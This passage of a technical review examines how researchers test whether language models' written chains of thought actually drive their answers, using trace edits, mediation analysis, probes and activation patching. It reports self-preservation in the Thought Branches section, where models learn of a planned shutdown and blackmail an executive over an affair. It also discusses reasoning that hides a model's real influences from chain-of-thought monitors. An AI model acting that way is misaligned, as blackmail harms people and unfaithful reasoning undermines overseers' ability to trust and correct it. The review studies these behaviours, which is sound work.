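Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, made edits with predictable results on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They took chains that had led four Qwen3 models to correct answers and replaced the correct answer in each with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, leaving all the evidence in the prompt. For comparison, they deleted the step most similar to a supporting sentence in the evidence, or had a small model paraphrase the chain while keeping every name and number. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, one of their two datasets. The last column is calculated from the differences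 they report between each edit and the paraphrase.

| Model | Wrong after the swap (%) | Gave the inserted title (%) | Wrong after deleting a step (%) | Wrong after a paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.1 | 29.6 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.7 | 38.9 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 30.8 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9 | 27.5 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

Paraphrasing rarely made an answer wrong, so new wording alone can't explain the effect of the swap. This result is much clearer than Parcalabescu and Frank's, where paraphrases often changed as many answers as mistakes did. The figure for the largest model is less certain because only 118 of its paraphrases kept all the names and numbers.

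The second column is the best evidence that the models used the inserted text. Each HotpotQA question comes with eight irrelevant paragraphs. If Qwen3-14B had just been confused and every wrong answer had been a random choice among those paragraphs' titles, it would have given the inserted title in about 6% of cases. It actually did so in 30.8%. The other wrong answers, about 20% of all answers, are weaker evidence because they could not be predicted from the edit.

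The models could have copied the title without following the rest of the chain. Other results from Li and colleagues suggest that the conclusion mattered most. When they gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B only the last line of the chain, accuracy stayed within two points of its level with the full chain. This may also explain why deleting a supporting step had so little effect. Altering an intermediate number is a harder test if the model has to write the remaining lines itself, because the text then doesn't contain 447 for it to copy.

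In their main experiment, Li and colleagues made the chain and the evidence support different answers. They prepared two versions of the evidence, for instance giving Jimmy Fallon different birthplaces, and had a model write a chain from each. They then paired each chain with the other version of the evidence and asked for an answer in one of two ways. In continuation, the chain was in the model's thinking section and the answer followed immediately. In a separate call, the chain was part of a new user message, with the evidence after it.

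The table shows the results on HotpotQA. The first column of figures comes from pairs in which the chain and the evidence agreed, and the other two from pairs in which they conflicted.

| Model | Method | Accuracy lost without the chain (points) | Followed the chain (%) | Followed the evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Continuation | 4.7 | 69.4 | 24.0 |
| | Separate call | 4.7 | 15.9 | 78.0 |
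| Gemma4-E4B | Continuation | 5.2 | 77.6 | 13.6 |
| | Separate call | 8.3 | 19.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Continuation | 6.6 | 72.2 | 14.1 |
| | Separate call | 3.7 | 34.0 | 60.1 |

For gpt-oss-20b, removing the chain lowered accuracy by the same amount under both methods. An experimenter who ran only that test would have found no difference between the methods, although the model usually followed the chain under one and the evidence under the other. Few answers fit both predictions or neither, so general confusion explains little of this result.

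The models may have preferred some answers because they already knew them. When the chain gave the original answer, gpt-oss-20b followed it in 77.1% of continuations, compared with 61.7% when the chain gave the invented one. In both cases, though, the models followed the evidence much more often in a separate call. These rates also depend on the prompt layout, not only on the model. Moving the chain after the evidence in Gemma4-E4B's separate call reduced the share of answers that followed the evidence from 74.2% to 37.8%.

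Making the chain and the evidence conflict shows which one the model follows when they disagree. Normally they agree and either could produce the answer, so the test doesn't show which one the model uses in those cases.

### Measuring probabilities instead of changed answers

An edit can influence a confident model without changing its answer. Siegel and colleagues illustrate the problem with two edits, one that raises the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% and one that raises it from 1% to 49%. With two possible answers, only the first changes the model's choice, but the second has a much larger effect. They measure the effect by the total variation distance between the probabilities before the edit, P, and after it, Q:

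TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over the possible answers x. With two answers, the distance is 0.02 for the first edit and 0.48 for the second.

Siegel and colleagues used this distance to improve the test by Atanasova and colleagues, which inserts a word into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Under the original scoring, a model could pass by repeating the whole input in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the word. A model gets a high score only if it mentions influential words more often than words that make little difference.

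The two scoring rules gave conflicting results for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers after giving them. By the original rule, it did better on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, than on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, since its explanations failed to mention the decisive word in 24.1% of ECQA cases and 29.3% of e-SNLI cases. But its correlation score was only 0.083 on ECQA, compared with 0.411 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations repeated so much of the input that mentioning a word was little evidence that it had mattered.

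Measuring probabilities only partly solves the problem of high initial confidence. If the edit in the earlier example lowers an answer's log-odds from 10 to 7, the probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.91%. If both parts of the True-Thinking Score showed an effect this small, the step would count as decorative. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, altering a step that checked a trigonometric result changed a model's confidence by about six parts in a trillion. When an answer is almost certain, it is hard to tell from changes in probability whether the model ignored a step or the step had a moderate effect.

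Log-odds would show the same shift of 3 however confident the model was, but they also magnify differences between very small probabilities. Siegel and colleagues preferred the total variation distance partly because such differences rarely affect the model's choice. That is reasonable for studying which answer a user will get, but it would be better to report both measures when testing whether a model used a step.

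Neither measure shows why a shift is small. A model that fully repairs an altered step may show no shift at all. The tester also needs access to the probabilities, which companies don't always provide. When a model writes more reasoning before it answers, the probabilities aren't enough, because the answer then depends on which continuation the model writes. The tester has to sample many continuations and count how often each answer appears.

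### Letting the model write the replacement

Inserted text may have little effect because it doesn't fit the reasoning around it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a scenario from Anthropic in which an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models then threaten to reveal the affair.

The researchers added sentences that might discourage the threat, such as "But is that ethical?", at chosen points in the chain. They wrote some by hand and took others from different chains. For comparison, they had the model generate many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning. The handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed how often the model blackmailed, while the resampled sentences had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets.

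A model processes the same words in the same context identically, whoever wrote them, so the difference must come from which sentences each method selects. Resampled sentences may fit the context better, as Macar and colleagues argue, but they may also be more specific about the plan. Either way, the finding weakens any null result from a handwritten edit, because a more natural sentence with a similar meaning might have changed the outcome.

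The effects on the next few words were less clear-cut. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. But similar shares changed the model's plan, 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of resampled ones.

Resampling can also show when a model restores what the experimenter removed. If the model writes a deleted idea again two sentences later, the deletion will seem to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore remove a sentence, let the model continue, and look for a similar sentence in the new text. If they find one, they repeat the process from there until the idea no longer appears. They call the number of rounds the sentence's resilience. They then compare the original chain's outcomes with those of continuations in which the idea never returned.

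Across four models, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcomes. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision came from noticing the leverage and forming a plan, and that the survival statements were more like rationalisations.

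The result for plans is partly built into the method, which keeps only continuations that never mention a blackmail plan. Such continuations will seldom end in blackmail, whether or not the removed sentence caused the original plan. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, because blackmail remained common when the statements were gone. But it concerns only what the model writes. The emails about the shutdown were still in the prompt, and Macar and colleagues acknowledge that a black-box method can't rule out a motive that the model doesn't write down.

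Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the effect of each reasoning step without any edits. They sample 50 continuations from just before the step and 50 from just after it, and call the difference in how often the model reaches its original answer the step's advantage. In one geometry solution, two steps both began "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested looking for an error. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

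Since the model itself writes every continuation, unfamiliar text can't explain a null result. But a step can have zero advantage and still be essential. If a model always writes 604 as its first subtotal, sampling from before that line will produce 604 again and leave the answer just as likely. In a similar example from Du and colleagues, a model evaluates a logical expression correctly every time. Each part of the working is logically necessary, but none has any advantage, because the model would have written it anyway.

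This limits one of Du and colleagues' broader conclusions. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the correct answer at every point of the chain in 61% of responses, up from 24% with the mode off. They infer that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But the probability at the start is the model's chance of success after it writes out all its reasoning. A model that reliably solves a problem by writing out its reasoning, but can't solve it otherwise, would show the same pattern.

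The same ambiguity affects their experiment with hints. They gave Qwen3-1.7B anecdotes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, along with a hint that the author wasn't. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer was 58% without the hint and 15% with it. The hint made the answer more predictable, but it may have done so either by bypassing the written reasoning or by steering it reliably to the same conclusion.

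### How large an effect a null result rules out

A null result is more informative when the experimenter can say how large an effect it rules out. Suppose they sample n continuations with a step and n without it, and compare how often each group reaches the original answer. Du and colleagues use a standard formula for the smallest difference this comparison can reliably detect:

δ ≈ (z₁ + z₂) √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

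Here p is how often the model reaches the original answer without the step, z₁ sets the false-alarm rate, and z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real difference. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ + z₂ is about 2.8. With 50 continuations per group and p = 0.5, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 0.28. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 392 per group. With only 50 per group, a test could easily miss the effect of a step that raises the chance of the original answer by 20 percentage points.

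Even if no answer changes, the true rate of change may not be zero. After n independent trials without a change, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Siegel and colleagues tried 20 random words at each of four positions in an input and kept the 16 insertions (20%) that a language model rated most sensible. If those had been a random sample of possible insertions and none had changed the answer, the 95% upper limit on the share of insertions that change it would still be 17%.

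Du and colleagues pool neighbouring steps between which the chance of reaching the answer stays about the same, which increases statistical power. A stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 continuations, enough to detect a change of 0.1. They call a step consequential only if there is at least a 95% probability that its advantage exceeds 0.1 in either direction, and they call all other steps uninformative. This rule is good at preventing false alarms, but in simulations it missed about half of all jumps of 0.15, so some steps labelled uninformative may have had an effect that the method failed to confirm.

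Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test. The experimenter chooses a margin, the largest effect that would still be too small to matter, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. An interval that includes zero isn't enough, because it may also include large effects.

Li and colleagues' comparison of continuation with separate calls shows the difference. They describe the accuracy gained from the chain as comparable under the two methods. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, the gains differed by 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +1.5. That interval fits easily within a margin of 5 points, but those for the other five combinations of model and dataset don't. For Gemma4-E4B on the other dataset, the interval runs from −9.0 to −0.8. All six fit within a margin of 10 points, which is still much smaller than the differences of 30 to 61 points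 in how often the models followed the evidence. The main conclusion therefore holds, but "comparable" is a strong word for some of the individual results.

An average effect near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out. In the continuation runs for gpt-oss-20b, removing the chain lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points but changed 19.7% of the answers. Some of these changes may have been only in wording, and others may have turned a wrong answer into a right one. Both figures are needed to judge how much the answers depended on the chain.

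A null result also needs a positive control, an edit that should change the answer if the experiment is working. A blind baseline gives the score of a system that ignores the input, while a positive control shows that the system under test can respond to the kind of text being edited. In a condition that could serve as a positive control, Li and colleagues replaced Qwen3-4B's chain with one from another question. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 48.0% to 7.2%, although the correct evidence was still in the prompt. The small effect of deleting a single step therefore can't mean that the model ignores the chain's content. But such a drastic replacement doesn't show that the experiment could detect the effect of a subtle edit. Showing that requires a range of controls, including some with effects close to the chosen margin.

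More data can't solve the problem of repair. Adder C reads every line of the chain, but when the question is present, corrupting the chain has exactly zero effect on C. With enough trials, the confidence interval will therefore fit within any margin.

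## Measuring how much of an effect passes through the written reasoning

If a hint changes a model's answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the hint may have acted through the written reasoning or bypassed it. Statisticians developed causal mediation analysis to measure how much of an effect takes each route. Let X be 1 if the prompt contains the hint and 0 if it doesn't. M(1) is the chain of thought the model writes with the hint, and M(0) is the one it writes without it. Y(x, m) is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer to prompt x followed by chain of thought m.

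Comparing ordinary runs with and without the hint gives the total effect:

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Both the prompt and the chain differ between these runs. To separate their effects, researchers pair one prompt with the chain from the other. The hinted prompt with the unhinted chain gives the natural direct effect, and the unhinted prompt with the hinted chain gives the natural indirect effect:

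natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

They then average each effect over many questions. Medical researchers use the same definitions but can't create the mixed cases, since a patient can't take a drug while their blood pressure responds as if they hadn't. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) explains that medical researchers need an extra assumption about such cases to work out the effects from their data. With a language model, the experimenter can create the mixed cases by pasting the text together and running the model on it, although the mismatched text may be unlike the text it was trained on.

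### When the hint and the chain are each enough

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer if the prompt contains the hint or the chain favours that answer. Suppose also that the chain favours the hinted answer exactly when the prompt contains the hint. The table shows Y for each combination.

| | Chain from the unhinted prompt | Chain from the hinted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hint absent | 0 | 1 |
| Hint present | 1 | 1 |

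The total effect is 1 − 0 = 1. The direct and indirect effects are also 1 each, because adding the hint is enough with the unhinted chain, and the hinted chain is enough without the hint, so the two effects add up to twice the total.

If the hint stays in the prompt and only the chain changes, the effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = 1 − 1 = 0. Whether the chain appears to matter therefore depends on the baseline, since it seems to account for the whole effect when the hint is absent and for none of it when the hint is present.

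The next table compares this model with three others. The interaction is the indirect effect with the hint present minus the indirect effect with it absent.

| The model gives the hinted answer if | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect, hint absent | Indirect effect, hint present | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hint is present or the chain favours it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
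| The hint is present and the chain favours it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The chain favours it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The hint is present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) calls the version with the hint absent the "pure" indirect effect and the other the "total" indirect effect. But statisticians have used the name "natural indirect effect" for both, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Two papers could therefore correctly report natural indirect effects of 1 and 0 for the same model.

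Some researchers calculate the indirect effect by subtraction, which also commits them to a baseline. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), a study of how an AI agent's earlier actions affect its later ones, subtracts the direct effect from the total. For the model in the first row, if the experimenter starts from the unhinted run and adds the hint, subtraction leaves no effect for the chain. If the experimenter starts from the hinted run and removes the hint but keeps the chain, the answer doesn't change, so the direct effect is 0 and subtraction leaves the whole effect for the chain.

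Most tests that edit the chain leave the question in the prompt, so their null results can have the same cause as the 0 in the first row. Running all four combinations would reveal the overdetermination, but it wouldn't show whether the hint or the chain produced the answer in the ordinary hinted run, just as no combination of inputs distinguishes adder C from adder D.

### Swapping questions and chains

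Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, changed the question instead of adding a hint. For example, they had GPT-4 turn "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" into the same question about Neptune. They collected a chain of thought for each version, then measured how much accuracy fell when they replaced only the chain (the indirect effect) or only the question (the direct effect). The table shows results for general-knowledge questions (StrategyQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K).

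| Model | Task | Accuracy (%) | Indirect effect (points) | Direct effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | StrategyQA | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| | GSM8K | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | StrategyQA | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| | GSM8K | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |

These models are old, but the maths results show a lasting problem with the method. GPT-4 had a much smaller indirect effect than ChatGPT, and Paul and colleagues found that it often treated the swapped-in steps as wrong and then wrote correct ones. It must have processed the steps to do this, so its low indirect effect, like adder C's, can come from repairing the chain.

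The result also depends on which model wrote the reasoning chain. ChatGPT's indirect effect on StrategyQA was 15.3 points with its own chains but 2.6 with chains written by GPT-4. Paul and colleagues call the second figure a "controlled" effect. In standard usage, which *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) follows, a controlled direct effect is measured with the mediator fixed at the same value for everyone, so Paul and colleagues are using the word differently.

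Paul and colleagues also found that Llama 3 70B's indirect effect fell from 66.9 points on two-step maths problems to 37.5 on six-step ones, and concluded that longer reasoning is less faithful. But a swap can't lower accuracy by more than its starting value. If the model got fewer of the longer problems right, the indirect effect could fall for that reason alone.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, also intervened separately on the prompt and the chain of thought. Replacing numbers in GPT-3.5's chain of thought with random ones reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 74.2% to 1.8%, but its accuracy on additions of long numbers only from 78.2% to 76.4%. Suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt caused no loss on GSM8K but reduced accuracy on the additions to 22.8%. Bao and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought causes the answer on GSM8K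 but not on the additions.

The second conclusion rests on a null result obtained with the question still in the prompt, so the model repairing its working could also explain it. But when given perfect working for the additions, the model was 76.8% accurate, no better than with its own. A model that read and repaired its working should have done better with perfect working, unless all its mistakes came when it wrote down the final sum. This makes a different mechanism more likely here than the null result alone would.

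### Hints that act through reasoning that doesn't mention them

Zaman and Srivastava used mediation analysis on chains of thought that don't mention a hint. They measured the probability of the hinted answer and used the unhinted run as the baseline for both the direct and indirect effects. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect, which passes through the written reasoning, differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. A hint can therefore change the reasoning in a way that favours the hinted answer, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint.

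The chains show how this can happen. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. In another, it skipped options it had considered in the unhinted run. Zaman and Srivastava also found that hinted chains can shift the answer by making the other options less likely, not only by making the hinted one more likely.

The direct effect was usually larger when metadata in the prompt gave the answer away, while the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the correct options in the solved examples and the suggested option in the question. With the metadata hint, Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, had a negative indirect effect on both datasets tested. The reasoning it wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than the reasoning it wrote without the hint did, so the written reasoning can't by itself explain the switch to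 the hinted answer in those cases.

A positive indirect effect from this baseline shows that the chain can change the answer without the hint, but not that the answer depended on the chain when the hint was present, since the effect is also 1 in the overdetermined case. The study's other results suggest that this matters in practice. With the metadata hint, Llama-3.3-70B had a nonzero indirect effect on both datasets. But when Zaman and Srivastava kept the hint and replaced the chain with three dots, the answer changed in only 1 of 471 cases on one dataset and none of 188 on the other. We would expect this if the hint was enough by itself, although replacing the chain with three dots is a different test from replacing it with an unhinted chain.

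With the black-squares hint, by contrast, replacing Qwen-3-32B's chains with dots changed 47 of 65 answers on science questions. Zaman and Srivastava also used a test that trains a model to forget a single reasoning step, then checks whether its answer changes. For every hint and dataset, at least half of the eligible chains from Llama-3.2-3B passed. The model answers without a chain in this test, so a pass shows that the answer depends on something the model had learned, but doesn't show that it depends on the written text.

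The language model that judged whether chains acknowledged the hint found only 31% of the acknowledgements that human annotators found, so some chains counted as failing the hint test may have passed. Zaman and Srivastava repeated both tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

Macar and colleagues examined where in the chain of thought a hint takes effect. They took 40 exam questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a small DeepSeek-R1 model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, then its first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

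The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, and no single sentence was responsible. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint biases many small decisions. But they selected chains that ended in the hinted answer, and a chain that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might show a similar rise. Comparing the two kinds of chain would show how much of the pattern comes from the hint. They also found that the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. This is better evidence that the hint changed the reasoning, because they counted the word across all the chains they sampled.

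### Holding the model's internal state fixed

Pasting in text doesn't fully separate the two routes. If a chain written without the hint is pasted after a prompt that contains it, the model's internal states at the words of the chain may still carry information about the hint, because the model processes those words with the hint in context. Whether this counts as part of the direct effect depends on whether the mediator is defined as the text alone or also includes the model's internal states.

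In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied a model that diagnosed thyroid disease from a patient description. They looked at cases where including one detail raised the chance of the correct diagnosis by at least 8 percentage points. They took chains of thought the model had written without that detail and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. They then inserted the detail into the prompt, kept the chain and its internal states fixed, and made the model answer.

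The direct effect averaged about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14% for a note that the patient had a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the reasoning, although the chains almost never gave either detail as a reason for the diagnosis. A small direct effect is more informative here than a positive indirect effect because it counts against overdetermination. If the detail had been enough to change the diagnosis without a change in the chain, the direct effect would have been large.

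But Bürger and colleagues inserted the detail after the model had settled on an answer, when it may have been too confident for new information to change the probability much. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The figures cover two details and one diagnosis, so they may not hold for other kinds of information.

### An index of reliance on the chain

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, describe an audit that changes the model's hidden states and leaves the text alone. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. The researchers run a prompt with a chain of thought and one without, then copy hidden states from the second run into the positions of the chain in the first. They record how far the log-probability of a given answer falls, and call this d₁. As a control, they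 do the same at randomly chosen positions outside the chain, which gives d₂. The CoT Mediation Index for a layer is then

index = max(0, d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

The index is 0 if both falls are close to zero, and the denominator has a minimum value to limit the effect of very small numbers. If the log-probability falls by 0.6 for the chain and 0.2 for the control, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Falls of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 0.5, because the index measures how specific the effect is to the chain, not how large it is.

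Sathyanarayanan and colleagues calculated the index for a true and a false answer to each of ten questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. According to the paper's appendix, the "chain" in these prompts was just the sentence "Let's think step by step", followed immediately by the final answer. The index was 0 in 17 of the 20 cases and never rose above 0.01. They describe this as near-total bypass, but the prompts contained no reasoning to bypass, so the result shows only that this sentence had little effect.

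The GSM8K prompts did contain worked solutions. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested 20 problems on DialoGPT-large, an old model for casual conversation, and got index values from 0 to 0.868, including 0 on five problems. They suggest that the model relies on the chain more when it would otherwise give the correct answer a low probability. The problem with the highest index fits this, but that probability was even lower for one of the five problems with an index of 0.

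In a comparison of eleven models on 20 StrategyQA questions, the average index ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.12 for a small Phi model. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082 and the much larger Phi-4 only 0.007, which Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's training in reasoning. The prompts used facts and sub-questions from the dataset, so the index measured how the models used text they had not written.

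A low index is also weak evidence that a model ignores the chain. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may read the chain in early layers and move the information to other positions, so replacing the chain's hidden states in a later layer would have no effect. The question also stays in the prompt, so an answer that the model could produce from either the question or the chain gets a low index too. Finally, the copied states come from a prompt without a chain, which is shorter and may contain the final answer or nothing at all at the positions where the chain would be.

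### Interactions between several mediators

Interactions also affect activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied it in attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Researchers can run the original prompt with a head's activation from an altered prompt, or run the altered prompt with the original activation. The two measurements correspond to the indirect effects with the hint present and absent, and they differ by the same interaction term.

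The difference can be large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and measured how strongly it preferred the right name, "Mary", to the wrong one. Restoring one head's original activation in the altered run raised this score by 2.58, more than for any other head. Removing that activation from the original run lowered the score by only 0.29, ranking the head twelfth. The interaction was −2.28, so this is close to the overdetermined case in the worked example, where the rest of the network can largely compensate for removing the head's activation.

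Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the effects of the head and the rest of the network simply add up. Otherwise, its possible size grows with how much the altered prompt changes each of them. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation was as low as 0.10 in a larger version of GPT-2.

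Replacing several components at once adds further terms. For two components A and B, starting from the original prompt,

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + interaction of A and B

The same equation applies to lines in a chain of thought. If a chain states the total twice, for example, the answer may change only when both copies are wrong. The equation is then 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, and the whole effect comes from the interaction between the two copies. With k components there are 2ᵏ − k − 1 possible interactions, so a chain of 20 lines has more than a million, and testing each line separately measures none of them.

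Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small as the circuit for the name task. Replacing the activations of those 26 heads lowered the score by 4.75, and replacing those of the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than replacing the 26 alone. The other heads helped when the circuit was intact, but pushed the model towards the wrong name once the circuit's activations were replaced.

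A head's interaction with the rest of the network doesn't show which other heads are involved. Four backup heads had negative interactions, which could mean that they duplicate the main name-copying heads. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the main heads, three of the four had about the same effect as before. Another backup head had shown almost no interaction with the rest of the network, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

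## Reading and steering hidden states

Researchers can also try to read a model's hidden states. If they could read the total 647 there before the model in the opening example wrote any working, the model must have reached it without the written sums. Finding a sign of the inserted error there would suggest that the model had registered it, even if the model continued without mentioning it.

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. Yuan and colleagues trained one to tell whether a written solution was wrong. They had a model solve 100 competition maths problems, recorded the hidden state h at the last token of each solution, and labelled the solutions right or wrong. They then fitted a list of weights w and a constant b:

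p(wrong | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. They trained a probe at each of several layers and kept the one that did best on solutions left out of training. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

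The main limitation of probes is that a hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use. An adder F could add the two numbers as soon as it sees them, ignore the result, and then work exactly like adder C, which checks and repairs the chain. A probe would find 647 before F wrote its first line, but the answer would still come from the chain. Something similar happens in real models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer picked out the correct value in 73.9% of trials where the model had just given a wrong one, compared with about 2% for guessing.

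### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on questions with two possible answers. They took the hidden state at the colon after "Let's think step by step", just before the reasoning began. Their probe was the difference between the average states before a "yes" and before a "no". The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

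| Task | AUROC before any reasoning | Accuracy without chain → with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4 → 87.8 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8 → 88.6 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.956 | 77.8 → 89.0 |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4 → 89.6 |

The answer was easiest to read in advance on the tasks where the chain helped least, as we would expect if the model settles easy questions early. But the chain could still change an answer that was readable beforehand. On anachronisms, a chain arguing for the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers. On the sports questions, replacing Gemma 2 9B's chain with three dots changed 52% of its answers. The probe may have picked up something that merely predicts the answer, such as how odd the sentence seems, and the model may still have needed its reasoning to get from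 that to an answer. Cox and colleagues think their probes find general concepts like "impossible" rather than a stored answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, but attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token written so far, worked much better. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

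At many points in each chain, the researchers compared three predictions of the model's final answer: the probe's, the answer the model gave when forced to stop there, and the guess of another language model that read only the text. They measured how much faster the text reader's accuracy rose than the accuracy of the other two. They treat a large difference in these rates as a sign of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing without revealing that it is already confident.

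| Model | Questions | Gap between probe and text reader | Gap between forced answer and text reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU (mostly recall) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On one MMLU question, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% from the start. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. In 215 of its 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence began at 90% or more and never fell below that.

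This is good evidence that the text often lags behind what the model could already answer, but weaker evidence that the remaining text does nothing. The forced answers repeat Lanham and colleagues' early answering test, and a model that can answer early may still use the rest of its chain to check its answer. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for an older version of the language. At step 38 DeepSeek-R1 considered the newer version, and both the text and the probe switched to another option, so the earlier 90% confidence did not mean the model had settled on its final answer.

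Boppana and colleagues also report that moments of backtracking or sudden realisation occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's confidence shifts, but their figures show a smaller difference. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, such moments made up 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident responses and 4.5% in the others. The researchers found no consistent relation in time between these moments and the shifts in confidence.

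Yuan and colleagues used a probe to predict wrong solutions from the hidden state after the first step, with an AUROC of 0.79. A simple classifier given only the words of that step scored 0.59. They conclude that the model's hidden state indicates from the first step whether its reasoning will succeed, but the probe may instead have detected that the problem was hard. To control for difficulty, they compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong ones got higher error scores on average, though the difference was small for one of the four models. But this comparison used complete solutions, so it doesn't rule out difficulty as the explanation for the first-step result. Du and colleagues found that Qwen3 models were committed to a particular wrong answer from the start in only 1% to 3% of wrong responses with thinking mode off, and in 12.4% with it on. In most cases, then,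 an early sign of failure is probably not an early commitment to the wrong answer.

### Probes trained on behavioural labels

Jia and Mu tried to predict from Gemma-2-9B's hidden states whether the model would bypass, correct or follow an inserted error. For each of the 42 layers, they took the states before, at and after the altered step, compressed these 10,752 numbers to 128, and trained linear probes and small neural networks on them. They kept all continuations of a question together, in either the training data or the test data, so a probe couldn't do well just by recognising the question.

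The best probe for the three categories was right 75.3% of the time, compared with about 67% for always guessing "bypass", the most common label in the sample. The best probe for error propagation alone reached 86.2%.

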